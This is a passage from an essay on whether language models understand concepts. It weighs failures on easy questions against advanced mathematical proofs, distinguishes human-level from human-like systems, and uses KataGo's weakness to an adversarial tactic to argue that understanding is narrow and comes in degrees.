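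None of this settles the matter. Multiplying a feature by ten shows that it affects what the model writes, but output in which the model calls itself a bridge is hardly evidence that it uses the concept well. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still argue about whether their tools find a model's real features. And no such finding would persuade some sceptics. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning don't fit the kind of computation these models perform. If that were true, even a model with perfect scores wouldn't be reasoning, and models' failures would only illustrate a conclusion already reached on other grounds.

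Beckmann and Queloz describe memorized fragments and crude rules of thumb operating alongside more sophisticated mechanisms in a single model. A wrong answer may therefore show only that a rule of thumb produced that answer. To conclude more, researchers would have to check whether the model lacked a better mechanism or had one that something else overrode.

### Slips on easy questions and proofs of hard theorems

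Language models have failed at some very easy questions, such as whether a list of fruit contains "apple" and whether small kiwis count as kiwis. Over the same period they have become very good at mathematics. Keller and Eisenmann mention a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in the field, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out.

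A slip on an easy question is weak evidence about understanding, because given enough tries a system will probably make one whether it understands arithmetic fairly well or not at all. These proofs are much stronger evidence, since a system with no grasp of the mathematics is extremely unlikely to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It couldn't have memorized the proof, because nobody had found one before. The usual shortcuts wouldn't help either, because they give the right answer for the wrong reason, and a proof is only correct if its reasons are. A system can improve its chances by making many attempts and discarding those that fail a check, so some of the credit may belong to the checking. But one of the attempts still has to be right, and random writing would almost certainly never produce a correct proof.

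This is a serious problem for the view that such systems only match patterns in text they have seen, at least if "matching patterns" is meant to exclude mathematical understanding. If the phrase is broad enough to cover proving the Riemann hypothesis, it is no longer a criticism.

However, the proofs don't rule out failures on easy problems. KataGo was better than any human player when a beginner's tactic beat it, so a system can be very strong in a field and still have large weaknesses in it. The models that miscounted kiwis date from 2024 and did not produce the proofs, but in 2026 researchers were still finding large drops in newer models' performance, for example when GPT-5.2 had to predict what familiar programs would do with new inputs. To find out whether the systems that prove theorems have such weaknesses, researchers would have to test them on enough altered easy problems to measure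 a failure rate.

The contrast is less puzzling given the distinction Ying and colleagues draw between human-level and human-like systems. A system is human-level at a task if it does as well as people. It is human-like if it also makes similar mistakes and is unsure about the same things. The proofs are well beyond the level of nearly all people, but they aren't evidence about whether the system is human-like. An odd mistake on an easy question is good evidence that the system isn't human-like.

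### One ability or many

The argument from failure assumes that a system either understands a concept or doesn't. On that assumption, KataGo's games against champions show that it understands which groups of stones are alive, but its games against the attacking program show that it doesn't.

Understanding surely comes in degrees, but the results don't fit on a single scale. In the tests by Mancoridis and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far fewer mistakes than DeepSeek-R1 in editing examples (29% against 52%) but contradicted itself far more often (31% against 2%). Those gaps are too big to be chance, so neither model is simply further along than the other. Being able to define a concept, apply it, and stick to one's own judgements about it seem to be partly separate abilities in these models, even if they usually go together in people. That would also explain why tests written for people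 can mislead when models take them, since an examiner who asks for a definition is relying on those abilities going together.

A system may understand one domain and nothing else, but that domain can be much narrower than a whole subject such as Go. KataGo has trouble within Go itself, and reading systems that learned to ignore a distracting sentence at the end of a paragraph still gave wrong answers when one appeared at the start.

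A more careful claim names the concept, what the system has to do with it, and the range of inputs, because a failure rate always applies to a particular set of inputs. KataGo very rarely misjudges living groups in the positions that normal games produce, but does so very often when an opponent builds rings. This description fits everything researchers have seen KataGo do and can be used to predict how it will judge the next position, whereas "KataGo doesn't understand living groups" is too strong.
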